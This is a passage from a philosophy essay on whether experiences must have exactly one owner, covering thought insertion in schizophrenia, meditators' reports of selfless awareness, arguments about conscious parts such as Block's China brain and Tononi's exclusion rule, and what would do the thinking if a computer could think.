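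Brain scans would help more, but only to a degree. Cochrane thinks that activity at clearly different times in the two brains would favour two experiences, since an experience presumably happens at the same time as the corresponding brain activity. Simultaneous activity would fit either one experience or two. It would be striking if both girls reported seeing something move while the area that handles visual motion was active in only one brain. But each girl needs some activity in her own brain to make a report, and a sceptic could say that this activity gives each of them a separate experience.

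Cochrane proposes a test that would work in principle. A researcher would try to change how the experience feels to one girl without changing how it feels to the other, while leaving her attention, her attitudes and her ability to report alone. If this can be done, there are two experiences, and if it can't, there is one. No neuroscientist has that sort of control over a brain, and the procedure would be far too invasive to try on anybody.

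The test is also better at showing that there are two experiences than that there is one. If we made Krista's headache duller while Tatiana's stayed the same, the headaches would differ, so by Leibniz's Law they would be two. Failing to change one without the other is harder to interpret, because two experiences with a common cause could also change together. Two loudspeakers wired to one microphone make two sounds, as we can show by cutting one of the wires, but if we could adjust only the microphone, the sounds would always get louder together.

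Suppose surgeons connect the brains of two adults in the way the twins' brains are connected, and both adults feel pain. At noon the surgeons disconnect them, and one stops hurting while the other does not. When a dentist numbed Ann's jaw and Ben's toothache continued, we had good reason to count two pains. Here, however, someone who believes that pains can be shared can say that there was only ever one pain and that it lost one of its subjects, much as a firm can lose a partner and stay in business. A defender of the no-sharing claim will say that one pain ended and another continued. Both descriptions would fit a complete recording of the signals in both brains before and after noon.

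## Reports of thoughts that seem to belong to no one or to someone else

Mostly other people wonder whose experience is whose in the case of the Hogan twins, but some people with schizophrenia raise the question themselves about thoughts in their own minds. Psychiatrists call this symptom thought insertion. Billon (2011), in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?*, quotes a patient who had thoughts such as "Kill God" and said, "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't." The patient thought they came from "this chap, Chris", and added, "They are his thoughts." Another patient said that Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, "treats my mind like a screen" and flashes his thoughts onto it.

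Billon estimates that about a fifth of people with schizophrenia have inserted thoughts at some point. The thoughts come only occasionally, sometimes while the person is otherwise functioning normally. Patients deny that they are speaking figuratively when they describe them.

These patients usually say that a thought belongs to somebody else, not that it belongs to nobody, so even if we take them literally, they are not describing a counterexample to the ownership claim. They seem to make the mistake that Langland-Hassan thought Krista could make about the toy pony, of knowing a mental state from the inside but being wrong about whose it is. If Chris and the patient were both thinking the same token thought, the no-sharing claim would be false, but we have no reason to believe that Chris was thinking it.

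### Having a thought and producing it

G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham explain the reports by separating the subject of a thought from its author. On their view, the patient is the subject because the thought occurs in his mind. He accepts this at some level but denies that he produced the thought. In their example, Mary, a caring mother, finds the words "Bad mother" running through her head. The words don't fit anything she believes about herself, so she may get the strong impression that someone else is speaking to her.

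John Campbell proposes a similar distinction but uses the word "owner" differently. He thinks a thought is fully mine only if I can introspect it and my own long-standing beliefs and desires produced it. He adapts a theory that the psychologist C. D. Frith developed for bodily movements. In that theory, the brain predicts the result of each movement it commands and compares the prediction with the actual result. If the two don't match, the movement feels foreign. If thinking works the same way, a fault in the comparison could make someone's own thought seem to come from outside.

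The ownership claim is about the subject who has a thought, not the author who produces it. Ann has her toothache even though she doesn't produce it in the way she produces a plan for the weekend. So if Stephens and Graham are right, thought insertion doesn't undermine the claim.

Billon objects that people often have thoughts they don't feel they produced, without taking them for someone else's. He cites a finding that 90 per cent of people have had unwanted thoughts that resemble those of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients find these thoughts irresistible but still call them their own. A clash with self-image doesn't explain why some people attribute their thoughts to someone else, either. A loving parent with the disorder who has a thought of harming her child still takes the thought to be hers, and worries that she may be dangerous. Patients who recover may go on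 having such thoughts and calling them their own, but they stop believing that the thoughts reveal their character.

Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, suggest how Stephens and Graham could answer. Two people might both lack the feeling of having produced a thought, but only one might take this as good evidence that the thought is someone else's, so they would differ in their reasoning rather than in the thought itself. Howell and Thompson compare this with Capgras syndrome, in which people believe that a double has replaced a relative. These patients seem to lack the usual emotional response to a familiar face, but that response need not represent anyone as a brother or a wife. Similarly, whatever is missing from an inserted thought might not be a feeling that the thought is one's own.

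This weakens Billon's objection, but would weaken it more if someone could identify the difference in reasoning. *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion* defends authorship in another way. It argues that if a sense of ownership is demanding enough for these patients to have lost it, then it ultimately depends on the sense of agency, the feeling that one is producing the thought.

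### Thoughts without a feel

Billon thinks we should believe patients who say that a thought does not feel like theirs, but he also wants to keep the principle that every conscious thought feels like one's own. He reconciles the two by distinguishing two meanings of "conscious". The patient is easily and directly aware of the inserted thought, but there is nothing it is like for him to think it.

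On this account, a thought can seem to be *in* someone without seeming to be *his*. Billon says a thought seems to be in me if I don't have to go anywhere to find it and can't get away from it by moving. Ringing in the ears also passes this test, but nobody regards the ringing as one of his own thoughts. Billon thinks the "voices" many patients hear are closely related to inserted thoughts, and he cites a study in which only 10 of 50 patients described their voices as auditory.

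Howell and Thompson reply that Billon's proposal doesn't seem to fit the patient who compared his mind to a screen, because one sees the pictures that flash on a screen. Billon can say that the patient consciously experiences the thought being *presented* to him, as he might see a page of somebody's diary, but does not consciously think it. This is consistent, but it means that an inserted thought is not a conscious experience at all, and so is not an example of one that feels like nobody's.

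In *Thought Insertion Clarified*, Ratcliffe and Wilkinson (2015) avoid this result by proposing that patients experience the *contents* of thoughts as alien, not the episodes of thinking. The patient has something like a perception of a content, much as he might hear a voice. "They are his thoughts" would then resemble "Those are his words", which a listener can truthfully say of someone else's speech even though the experience of hearing it is entirely her own. This would explain how a thought can be in the patient's mind and yet not be his. It would also mean that the reports are not really about who owns a particular episode of thinking.

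### Hands that move by themselves

Researchers have used hypnosis to produce related experiences in healthy people, mostly with movements. *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements* compared voluntary movements of the right hand, with and without hypnosis, with movements that hypnotic suggestion made feel involuntary. To judge from its statistics, it had eleven participants. They rated their feelings about the hand and its movements from 0 to 10:

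| Condition | Control | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no hypnosis | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Voluntary, under hypnosis | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Involuntary, with awareness | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Involuntary, with reduced awareness | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Average ratings for control and ownership fell together. We would expect this if the sense of ownership depended on the sense of agency, but also if the participants didn't distinguish clearly between the two questions. The ownership ratings in the last condition varied widely between participants.

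*Autosuggestion* describes another experiment, in which Blakemore and colleagues told hypnotised people that a pulley would lift their arm but didn't use the pulley, so the participants did any lifting themselves. *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* states more generally that people produce the effects of hypnotic suggestions themselves, though they may not be aware of it.

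An ownership rating of 3.7 doesn't show that the hand has no owner, because we can see whose body it is attached to. It is harder to check whether a thought has an owner. We may be able to trace an inserted thought to activity in the patient's brain, but the no-bearer theory is compatible with that.

### Meditators who report no self

Some people describe experiences that seemed to belong to nobody, which would be more directly relevant than inserted thoughts to whether thoughts need a thinker. Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, asked meditators about "pure awareness", an experience of being aware of awareness itself. Their online survey ran in early 2020 and drew 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were usable. Of the 2,466 people who answered when asked whether they had ever had such an experience, 91.5 per cent said yes. Each participant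 was supposed to choose one episode and answer 92 questions about it, such as "Was there a sense of self?", on a slider from 0 to 100.

Gamma and Metzinger then settled on twelve groups of questions that people tended to answer in related ways. Together, these groups accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. In one group, participants who gave high ratings for emptiness and for a "pure knowing" that they had nothing to do with tended to give low ratings for a sense of self. Gamma and Metzinger regard this as evidence that awareness can be aware of itself without seeming to belong to anyone.

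We can't tell from the grouping how many people had no sense of self at all, because someone who moved the slider from 80 to 20 would fit the pattern too. The answers were also not very consistent. Two questions about "radiance" were almost identical, but only about half the participants rated them within ten points of each other.

Gamma and Metzinger list further problems. Most participants meditated regularly, and what they had read or been taught may have influenced their answers. One question asked whether "an emptiness that has awoken to itself" was a good description, a phrase that a newcomer to meditation would be unlikely to use. People may also have been recalling events from decades earlier. The survey was not a neutral test of whether consciousness requires a sense of self, since the University of Mainz's *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Project* lists the view that it does not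 require self-consciousness as a background assumption of the research.

They also raise a puzzle about memory. If remembering an event from one's own life means remembering it as something that happened to a conscious self, how can anyone remember a selfless experience as their own? They suggest that memory may add the self afterwards. But I don't think the report "I had an experience with no sense of self" contradicts itself. Ann can truthfully say "I slept for eight hours", although she had no sense of herself in dreamless sleep, because "I" refers to Ann whatever she was feeling at the time. The harder problem is whether someone who reports a selfless experience can tell the difference between remembering that the sense of self was absent and failing to remember that it was there.

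Someone who remembers losing her sense of self on a drug faces the same difficulty in establishing what was missing. Other researchers have studied experiences on psilocybin, a hallucinogen, using a questionnaire that covers pure awareness. Drugs are unlikely to explain most of the meditators' reports, since more than four in five said they did not regularly use any psychoactive substance.

### Does everything Ann feels also feel like hers?

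The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks that every experience has mineness, even those people don't reflect on. He gives the example of seeing a green apple, then seeing a yellow lemon, then remembering the lemon. Your last experience has a different object from your first and is a memory rather than a perception, but it differs more radically from someone else's experience. Zahavi infers that all your experiences share a first-personal character.

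Howell and Thompson agree that the experiences have something in common, since the same person had them all, but deny that they must therefore share a *feeling*. They say a feeling of mineness would have to contribute something to what the experience is like and also present or refer to the self. A constant hum at the edge of consciousness would meet the first condition, but it is unclear what would make it a feeling of *me* rather than, say, of *now*.

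Zahavi had anticipated part of this objection. He says that mineness is the special way in which an experience is present to whoever is living through it, not a quality like being sour or soft, and that those who look for such a quality are looking in the wrong place. Howell and Thompson think this account establishes only that Ann's experiences are hers and that she knows about them in a way that others don't. She could know about them in this way without any extra feeling.

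*Subjectivity and Non-Objectifying Awareness* (O'Conaill, 2022) tries to say more about the special way. When Ann looks back on her embarrassment, she treats it as a single thing with various features, and can ask when it began and whether she was also angry. While she was living through it, she wasn't aware of it as a separate thing in this way. Zahavi says that experiences are more like waves in a stream than wagons in a train. This makes Zahavi's view less obscure, but O'Conaill treats it as a further question whether someone who is aware of her experiences in this way is also aware of herself. If she isn't, the awareness doesn't meet Howell and Thompson's second condition. And if experiences don't come to us in separate units, introspection is a poor way to find out how many there are.

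Howell and Thompson admit they aren't sure they can find anything like mineness when they introspect. They suggest that when people do sense it, reflection has produced it. A tennis player returning a serve is aware of the ball, not of the experience as hers, but if she stops to ask whose experience it was, it will seem to be hers. She may then conclude that it had seemed that way all along, just as someone who opens the refrigerator to check the light may conclude that it is always on.

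Howell and Thompson add that we already hold certain beliefs when we reflect, including that someone must have each experience (the ownership claim) and that no more than one person can have it (the no-sharing claim). If they are right, Ann's experiences feel like hers partly because she already believes these claims, so the feeling can't be independent evidence for them. Their account is speculative, but Zahavi's comparison of the apple and the lemon doesn't rule it out, because making the comparison requires reflection.

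Even if Zahavi were right about the feeling of mineness, it would do little to support the no-transfer claim. Ann's mineness presumably feels just like Ben's, and if the feeling is the same in everyone, it can't show that this tasting could only have been Ann's. Howell and Thompson are sceptical of the alternative, that each person has a unique feeling of being herself, because a perfect physical duplicate of Ann would then have to feel different from Ann.

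### From the feeling to the fact

Someone might still try to base the ownership claim on mineness:

1. Every experience feels to someone like her own.
2. If an experience feels to someone like her own, she has it.
3. So every experience has an owner.

Inserted thoughts and selfless states seem to be counterexamples to the first step. Billon can answer that inserted thoughts are not conscious in the relevant sense, but this doesn't help with meditators, whose awareness is supposed to be vividly conscious. According to Howell and Thompson, Zahavi and Uriah Kriegel instead respond to cases like thought insertion by denying that these experiences lack "for-me-ness", their name for the first-personal character. The patient is, after all, aware of the thought in a way that Chris is not.

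This reply saves the first step by weakening it. If for-me-ness is still present when a patient sincerely insists that a thought isn't his, it is not what most people would call a feeling of ownership. It looks more like the fact that he is the one undergoing the thought. But then the first step already includes the claim that every experience has a subject, and the argument gives no reason to believe that claim.

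Nor does the lack of a feeling that a thought is one's own show that the thought has no owner. The French psychiatrist Hesnard had a patient who said he couldn't know whether he existed, because nothing could prove he was thinking. Descartes would have told him that wondering about this is itself thinking. Even someone who agreed with Lichtenberg that we should say only "it thinks" could point out that the patient's doubt doesn't settle what the thinking happens to.

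Somebody must be giving the report, so there is somebody who might own the thought. This doesn't prove that the person reporting the thought owns it, because a person could in principle report a thought that was in another mind, as Langland-Hassan supposed Krista did. In an actual case of thought insertion, there is no sign of a second mind connected to the patient's, so if the thought has a subject, it is almost certainly the patient. A defender of the no-bearer theory can accept that somebody gives the report, but will say that the thought and the report are two events in one bundle, and that the patient mistakenly leaves the thought out when he counts what the bundle contains.

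## Whether the parts of a thinking system can be conscious

A patient with thought insertion usually attributes the inserted thought to someone else, but he might instead suspect that a part of his own brain is thinking "Kill God" and that he is overhearing it. Some philosophers would rule out this possibility in advance because they accept the anti-nesting principle, on which a conscious subject cannot have conscious subjects among its parts.

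The anti-nesting principle is weaker than the claim that nothing made of parts is conscious. That claim implies that neither Ann's brain nor the animal it belongs to thinks. The anti-nesting principle allows her brain to think as long as none of its parts does. It also doesn't settle whether the part or the whole is the conscious one. We could use it to argue that Ann's brain cells feel nothing because she feels something, or that a nation feels nothing because its citizens feel something.

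### Putnam's swarm of bees

A version of the principle appears in *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975, first published in 1967), one of the founding papers of functionalism. Putnam proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He treats an organism as a machine with a table that gives the probabilities of each next state and movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. A "Description" of a system is a true statement that its states are related as such a table specifies. An organism can feel pain if it has a Description of the right kind, which probably has to include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage.

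Putnam adds that no organism able to feel pain "possesses a decomposition into parts which separately possess Descriptions" of that kind. He says this condition is meant to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing in pain, but he doesn't say what would be wrong with that. Roelofs reports Eric Schwitzgebel's complaint that Putnam never explains why the idea is absurd for actual swarms, let alone for swarms of conscious bees that might evolve one day.

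Putnam's clause is narrower than the anti-nesting principle, at least if every part in the decomposition must have a suitable Description. Ann can be divided into her head and her headless body. The headless body can't learn from experience, so the clause does not rule out both Ann and her head feeling pain. But if a conscious parasite became part of Ann, she could be divided into the parasite and everything else. Both of those parts could feel pain, so the clause implies that Ann could not.

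Ned Block used parasites and foetuses to attack crude versions of the principle. A defender can reply that a parasite is inside Ann without being part of her, or that it plays no role in her thinking. Block's more elaborate example avoids both replies. As Ann eats and breathes, she takes in microscopic aliens whose spaceships behave just like ordinary particles, until her brain consists of them but works exactly as before. It is hard to believe that she would stop feeling her toothache because aliens now piloted the particles in her brain.

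Schwitzgebel's example is a species of elephant-sized aliens who are friendly and talk well. Each contains a swarm of insects that are individually conscious but not very bright, and the swarm serves as its brain. Roelofs presents both examples as a challenge to people who believe that matter can be conscious. If ordinary matter can make up a conscious being, it seems odd that consciousness in the matter itself should prevent this. Someone who thinks that nothing with parts is conscious can avoid the challenge by saying that Ann's brain was never conscious, even before the aliens arrived.

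### A nation that simulates a brain

*The China Brain* (Block 1978), an extract from a longer paper, contains Block's best-known example. He imagines a body like yours with a hollow head. Lights in the cavity show what the senses are receiving, buttons move the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Little men carry out your machine table, with one man for each entry. For instance, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to "M" when the card shows "G" and light 17 comes on.

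Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, who numbered a billion at the time. Each person has a two-way radio, satellites display the state card, and for an hour the whole population controls an artificial body. This system has your functional organisation, so if functionalism is true, it should have your mental states. Block thinks we have reason to doubt that it has any, and particularly that it *feels* anything.

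He answers the objection that the nation would be too slow by imagining aliens who seem almost motionless until we watch them on time-lapse film. The nation's size is a bigger problem. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number of people required at 10 to the power of 30 million or more. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our reaction to a billion people may tell us little about it. The number is so large partly because each person handles only one entry in a table for a whole mind. A version with one person for each nerve cell would need far fewer people, though still more than China has.

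Block also asks whether a lump of grey tissue seems any more likely to have feelings than a crowd of little men. He admits that it doesn't, but points out that we know we have brains and feelings, so we know that systems with brains can feel. We don't know that the nation can feel. If the artificial body screams, the best explanation is that someone designed it to imitate us. This is a good reason not to treat the scream as evidence of pain, but it doesn't show that there is no pain.

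Putnam's clause would protect functionalism from the example, since it implies that the nation can't feel pain because each citizen separately can. Block rejects this defence and doesn't think it matters that the system contains people. Roelofs mentions another of Block's examples, a machine that looks up its replies in a list of every sensible hour-long conversation. The machine has no conscious parts, yet Block thinks it is obviously unintelligent because of how it produces its answers. But Block also describes a crowd whose members match the parts of a human brain in every respect that psychology can detect. He finds it plausible that this crowd has beliefs and memories, though he is as doubtful as before that it has feelings. Roelofs thinks these doubts probably do come from the crowd being made of people, since little else distinguishes it from an ordinary brain.

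Even if Block is right about the nation, the people who make it up are conscious, so his example is no evidence that modules in a brain lack consciousness. It is also no evidence that a system whose parts feel nothing cannot feel, since Block thinks that a brain can.

### From one owner to unconscious parts

The no-sharing claim may seem to supply the argument that Putnam left out. Suppose that a module in Ann's brain thinks that lemons are sour:

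1. The module has a token thought, e.
2. The module is part of Ann, and e is also the thought she has when she thinks that lemons are sour.
3. Ann is not the module.
4. So e has two subjects.
5. No token thought has two subjects.
6. So the module and Ann do not both have e.

This argument does not settle whether Ann or the module lacks the thought. People who use it to show that modules don't think assume that Ann does. Someone more confident that the module thinks could use the same steps to show that Ann doesn't. Eric Olson has pointed out that computer hardware also raises the question of which candidate is the thinker.

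The argument doesn't establish the anti-nesting principle either, because it concerns a thought that Ann and the module are both supposed to have. The alien pilots in her brain presumably have thoughts of their own, about fuel or their families, that Ann doesn't have. In that case no token thought has two subjects, although Ann and her parts are all conscious. To derive the anti-nesting principle from the no-sharing claim, we would need to add that a conscious whole always has whatever experiences its parts have.

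Even where the argument applies, there are two ways to let both Ann and her module think. One is to reject step 5 and say that they share e, as a car and its roof share a scratch. This is awkward for thoughts about oneself. Suppose the thought is "I am five feet tall", which is true of Ann and false of the module. If "I" refers to Ann, the module has a first-person thought that isn't about itself. If it refers to each of them, a single thought is both true and false. Madden suggests that "I" would probably refer to the organism, because our ways of knowing about ourselves mostly tell us about the organism. That avoids the contradiction, but Ann might still wonder how she knows that she isn't the module.

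The other way is to reject step 2 and count two tokens, one in Ann and one in the module. Kim's account of events gives this result if Ann and the module are each the substance of an event, because it counts events with different substances as different events. Ann's thought and the module's would then both seem to make her say "sour", although either would have been enough. And if every part that seems to think has its own thoughts, Ann's head contains many mental lives at once. One could say that her thought is nothing over and above the module's, so that they aren't separate causes, but then one needs to explain how one subject's thoughts can make up another's.

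### Can subjects add up?

Roelofs distinguishes three claims about conscious subjects and their parts:

- **Simplicity.** A conscious subject cannot have parts.
- **Anti-nesting.** A conscious subject cannot have parts that are conscious subjects.
- **Anti-combination.** The experiences of a subject cannot be explained by the experiences of its parts and the relations among those parts.

Each claim implies the ones below it, but not the ones above. A subject without parts has no conscious parts, and if it has no conscious parts, the experiences of its parts can't explain its own. But someone might accept anti-combination and reject anti-nesting, because they think that Ann's brain cells are conscious and cause a further consciousness, hers, which is not made out of theirs. James's hundred-and-first feeling was related to the first hundred in this way. A physicalist who thinks that unconscious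 cells explain Ann's experiences can also accept anti-combination, because it rules out only explanations that appeal to conscious parts.

Much of the argument over anti-combination comes from critics of panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter are conscious. Galen Strawson defended panpsychism by arguing that experience could not emerge from something with no experience at all. Goff (2006), in *Experiences Don't Sum*, replies that panpsychism still leaves the emergence of our own experience unexplained. If a billion particles in your brain each felt slight pain, it would be no easier to understand why they should produce a further subject, you, than if they felt nothing.

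Goff also argues that some combinations are contradictory. Suppose that ten little subjects, each in slight pain, make up one big subject in severe pain:

1. The little subjects' experiences are parts of the big subject's experience.
2. An experience is just how it feels.
3. So the way each little subject feels is part of the way the big one feels.
4. Each little subject feels slightly pained.
5. So feeling slightly pained is part of how the big subject feels.
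6. But the big subject feels severely pained, not slightly pained.

A light arm can be part of a heavy body without contradiction, so Goff needs the second step to show that feelings differ from weights. He takes this step from James, and argues that Galen Strawson has to accept it because Strawson thinks introspection reveals the essential nature of experience. Someone who thinks a pain may be more than it appears to be, such as a complicated process in the brain, can say that it is made up of slight pains that nobody notices. Goff acknowledges that physicalists usually think pains may be more than they appear, so his argument is much stronger against Strawson than against a neuroscientist who suspects that some part of the brain is conscious.

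Sam Coleman also argues that subjects cannot combine, because each has a point of view that excludes the others. If one subject sees only blue and another only red, a larger subject who sees both does not see either colour alone, so neither of the original points of view survives in it. Roelofs would say that the small subjects might share the colours they see with the large one, but not the absence of the other colour. Coleman concludes that panpsychists should keep the qualities in matter but give up the small subjects. This would require an exception to the ownership claim, since there would be instances of blue that nobody sees.

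Even if Goff's and Coleman's arguments are right, the parts of a conscious system might still be conscious, but their consciousness would not explain the consciousness of the whole.

### Descartes and Hobbes in one skull

David Barnett thinks that our ordinary idea of a conscious being requires it to have no parts. As Roelofs reports, he begins with pairs of people. We can wonder what it was like to be Descartes writing the *Meditations*, or Hobbes fleeing the English Civil War, but it seems absurd to wonder what it was like to be the *pair* of them. The argument is roughly this:

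1. A pair of people cannot be conscious.
2. This isn't because the two are too far apart or do not work together. If someone shrank Descartes and Hobbes, trained them to do exactly what the two halves of Ann's brain do, and put them in her skull, she would behave as before, but the pair would still not be conscious.
3. The best explanation is that a pair has parts and a conscious being cannot.
4. So conscious beings have no parts.

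An obvious objection is that we call people and dogs conscious although they have parts. Barnett replies that we may mean only that something conscious occupies the body, and that a body looks so continuous that we forget it has parts. He imagines magic goggles that show a human body as a scattered swarm of particles, and thinks that anyone wearing them would no longer be inclined to call it conscious. But goggles that showed a lake as scattered molecules might also make it hard to see how the lake could be wet, even though it is. Our reaction to the swarm of particles may be mistaken in the same way.

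In his reply to Barnett, Andrew Bailey offered two other explanations of the first step. One is that pairs do not exist, so when Descartes and Hobbes are in a room, there are two things to consider, not three. The other is that consciousness is maximal, meaning that no conscious thing is part of another conscious thing. On this explanation, the pair is unconscious because Descartes and Hobbes are conscious, not because it has parts. Barnett's argument fails if either explanation is at least as good as his own.

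To decide between simplicity and maximality, we need to consider a thing whose parts are *not* conscious. The two halves of an ordinary brain may not be conscious, yet most people don't find it absurd that the whole brain thinks. Barnett says that a pair of inanimate objects seems no better a candidate for consciousness than a pair of people, but two teacups, for example, also lack nearly everything else that a mind might need. So the example of the two philosophers supports the anti-nesting principle at least as well as it supports simplicity.

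Bailey's explanations have difficulties too. If Ann could go on feeling pain after aliens had replaced her particles, then conscious things can be parts of a conscious thing, and maximality can't explain why a pair can't be conscious. It is also less obvious that Descartes and Hobbes make up nothing once they are working together inside a skull. Another explanation, from Madden, is that we expect a conscious being to hold together as one connected thing, and two people don't, even when they shake hands. Or perhaps we are bad at judging what it would be like to be something so strange.

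### Does Ann's head think?

Barnett's pair seems unconscious even when it does the work of a brain. An argument that Madden examines leads to the opposite problem, that too many of Ann's parts seem conscious:

1. Suppose that surgeons could cut a human being down to a living head whose brain was, for a moment, in exactly the same state as Ann's brain is now. What remained would think and feel.
2. Ann's head, still on her shoulders, is just like that inside.
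3. Things that are exactly alike inside are alike in what they think and feel.
4. So Ann's head thinks and feels.

The argument also works for her brain, her upper half, and all of her except her left leg. Peter Unger noticed that atoms barely attached to the skin make the problem worse. For each of these atoms, there is a thing that includes it and a thing that doesn't, and both seem equally able to think. Unger concluded that if people are material things with parts, then where we thought there was one person, there are either trillions or none. At one time he denied that people exist, and at another he accepted immaterial souls.

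How bad this is depends on how we count experiences. A no-ownership theorist can say that all these overlapping things contain the same experiences, just as a chest and the room it stands in contain the same jewels. Roelofs can say that they are all subjects of the same experiences. On Lewis's way of counting, "There is one chair here" can be true even if many things that overlap almost completely qualify as chairs. Roelofs suggests we could count people this way too, as long as each extra thinker doesn't add a whole new mental life. But anyone who accepts the no-sharing claim must say that each extra thinker has its own toothache, so that when Ann's tooth hurts, there are a great many toothaches.

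Trenton Merricks avoids this by denying that Ann has a head or a brain. He believes that her atoms exist and make up only one thing, a human being, and that their arrangement does not determine her consciousness. He concedes that nobody could tell from outside exactly which atoms are part of her. His view gives Ann's thoughts one owner, but few people would stop believing in heads to get that result.

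Theodore Sider rejects the third step instead. He calls a property maximal if large parts of a thing with that property do not have it. For example, the part of a house that includes everything but one brick is not a second house, although it would be a house if someone removed the brick. If consciousness is maximal, the part of Ann that includes everything but one finger is not conscious, because it is part of something larger that is.

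This solution is harder to accept for pain than for houses. The house without the brick still keeps the rain off, and we refuse to call it a house mainly because we want to count houses sensibly. We might reserve the word "conscious" for Ann in the same way, while admitting that all of her except one finger has everything that makes a toothache hurt. But then there still seem to be two things in pain, and we have only changed how we count them. If Sider means that the smaller thing really feels nothing, we need to know why it would start to feel something if Ann lost the finger.

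Madden's preferred solution relies on the brain's function. A car minus one door contains an engine and wheels that move it, but engineers put them there to move the whole car. Likewise, nervous systems like Ann's evolved because they helped whole animals, rather than heads, to move around. Madden therefore suggests that something has mental states only if it has systems whose function is to link its own inputs, outputs and other states, a condition that Ann meets but her head does not.

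This explains why the larger thing is the thinker, and it also allows exceptions. Madden imagines a spy's car whose passenger seat is a second car, with its own engine and wheels, and can drive away by itself. Similarly, part of a brain could be a thinker if it had systems whose function was to serve that part. The drawback is that a creature assembled by chance, with a brain exactly like Ann's, would have no systems with such functions and so no toothaches, even if it complained of them.

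Someone might instead say that the thinker is the *smallest* thing that is enough for an experience. That would probably be a region of the brain, just as the dent in a car is really in one door. But Madden points out that hearing a sound and seeing a colour may depend on different regions. There would then be several small thinkers instead of one large one, and perhaps none of them would be what Ann means by "I".

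### Letting the most integrated system win

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, roughly the extent to which a system as a whole carries information beyond what its parts carry separately. This alone would make many overlapping systems conscious, so Tononi adds an exclusion rule. As Roelofs states it, a system is not conscious if it is part of another with at least as much integrated information, or if it contains one with more.

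The rule supplies the answer that the no-sharing argument lacked, since it determines which candidate is conscious. It differs sharply from the other proposals, as two cases show:

| Proposal | Ann, and all of her except one finger | Block's nation and its citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's clause | Both may feel pain | Only the citizens feel pain |
| Sider's maximality | Only Ann is conscious | No verdict, since one citizen is not a large part of the nation |
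| Madden's functions | Only Ann thinks | Both may think, if the radio network has the function of controlling the artificial body |
| Tononi's exclusion rule | Probably neither, but a region of Ann's brain | Either the nation or the citizens, depending on which is more integrated |

The last entry is the most surprising. Suppose the citizens gradually improve their radio links. If the nation ever had as much integrated information as the most integrated system inside any citizen's head, all the citizens would become unconscious at that moment, even if little had changed inside their heads. They might go on talking and pressing buttons as before, and none of them could notice the change.

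Roelofs reports two arguments Tononi gives for the rule. The first is that experience has definite borders. But a room has definite borders and can still be inside a house. Similarly, Ann's experience may have definite borders even if the experience of a smaller or larger subject has different ones. The second is that extra minds are unnecessary. When two people talk, Tononi says, we assume that there are two consciousnesses, not a third that includes them both. Roelofs answers that nobody was tempted to believe in the third until Tononi proposed that any amount of integrated information could be enough for consciousness.

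The appeal to economy also depends on how wholes relate to their parts. If the experiences of a whole are just those of its parts in certain relations, believing in the whole adds nothing to the theory. Extra minds make a theory less economical only if each is something new. So the second argument relies on anti-combination, and anyone who rejects that will think the exclusion rule complicates the theory for no benefit.

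### Vallicella's fire and the brain

William Vallicella goes further than the exclusion rule and argues that nothing material is conscious. Vallicella, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Unity of Consciousness*, is responding to people such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who believe that advanced AI systems are already conscious. His argument begins with an ordinary experience of sitting by a fire:

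1. He sees the flames, feels the heat, smells the smoke and hears the logs crackle, all in one consciousness of one fire.
2. This consciousness is a simple unity.
3. Every portion of a brain, however small, has parts outside one another.
4. What has parts is not simple.
5. So no portion of a brain unites the experience.

He takes similar reasoning to apply to any material system. AI systems are material, so they are not conscious.

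Like Leibniz, Vallicella infers something without parts from the unity of an experience, and he faces Kant's objection that a united thought might come from many things acting together. His example of three people separately hearing the notes of a tune adds little to Kant's example of the verse, but his example of a major chord strengthens the objection. He says that when someone hears the chord, her whole consciousness consists of smaller ones, although it is more than their sum. If so, a consciousness can have parts and still be united. This contradicts the second step unless "simple" means something other than "without parts", in which case the fourth step may be false.

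Even if the argument works, it applies to Ann's brain as much as to a computer. Vallicella accepts this when he says that no material system can be conscious. But Ann is conscious, so on his view either something immaterial is conscious in her case, or her consciousness is an immaterial product of her brain. He does not commit himself to a soul, and he raises the second possibility as an open question. Either way, Ann is conscious even though her brain is made of parts. Vallicella would therefore need a reason unrelated to parts to show that a computer could not have an immaterial companion or product of the same kind.

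He ends more cautiously, saying that even if his arguments are not decisive, they make it reasonable to reject the claim that AI systems are conscious. But they would make it equally reasonable to reject the claim that brains are conscious. Block's point about the nation is more useful to someone who doubts only that computers are conscious. Each of us knows of at least one case in which consciousness accompanies a working human brain, whatever the connection between them, and nobody has the same kind of knowledge about a computer.

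## What would own the thoughts of a computer

Suppose Vallicella is wrong and a material system can think. If somebody programs the computer on Ann's desk so well that thinking goes on in it, what does the thinking? In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Olson (2019) observes that philosophers have argued at length about whether anything in a computer could count as a thought, but have hardly discussed what the thinker would be. He believes we can't establish that machine thought is possible until we have a satisfactory answer, or at least know that there is one.

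Olson relies on the ownership claim. He argues that if thoughts could occur in a computer without anything thinking them, they could also occur that way in a human being, and his own thoughts would then give him no reason to believe that he exists. A bundle theorist will reply that Olson does exist, as a bundle of thoughts. But then the bundle is the thinker, and Olson includes bundles among his candidates. So his argument requires only that something thinks the thoughts, not that the thinker is distinct from them.

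### Five things that might think

The obvious answer is that the computer itself thinks, just as Ann does if she is an animal. Olson calls this the computer-hardware view. Suppose Ann runs Think 1.3, his imaginary program for producing intelligence, for one hour. On the hardware view, an object made of metal, plastic and silicon is intelligent for that hour and has no intelligence afterwards. Many people would rather say that running the program creates a thinker and that erasing the data destroys it. They may also think that the thinker could move to Ben's computer if its data were transferred, even though no hardware would move.

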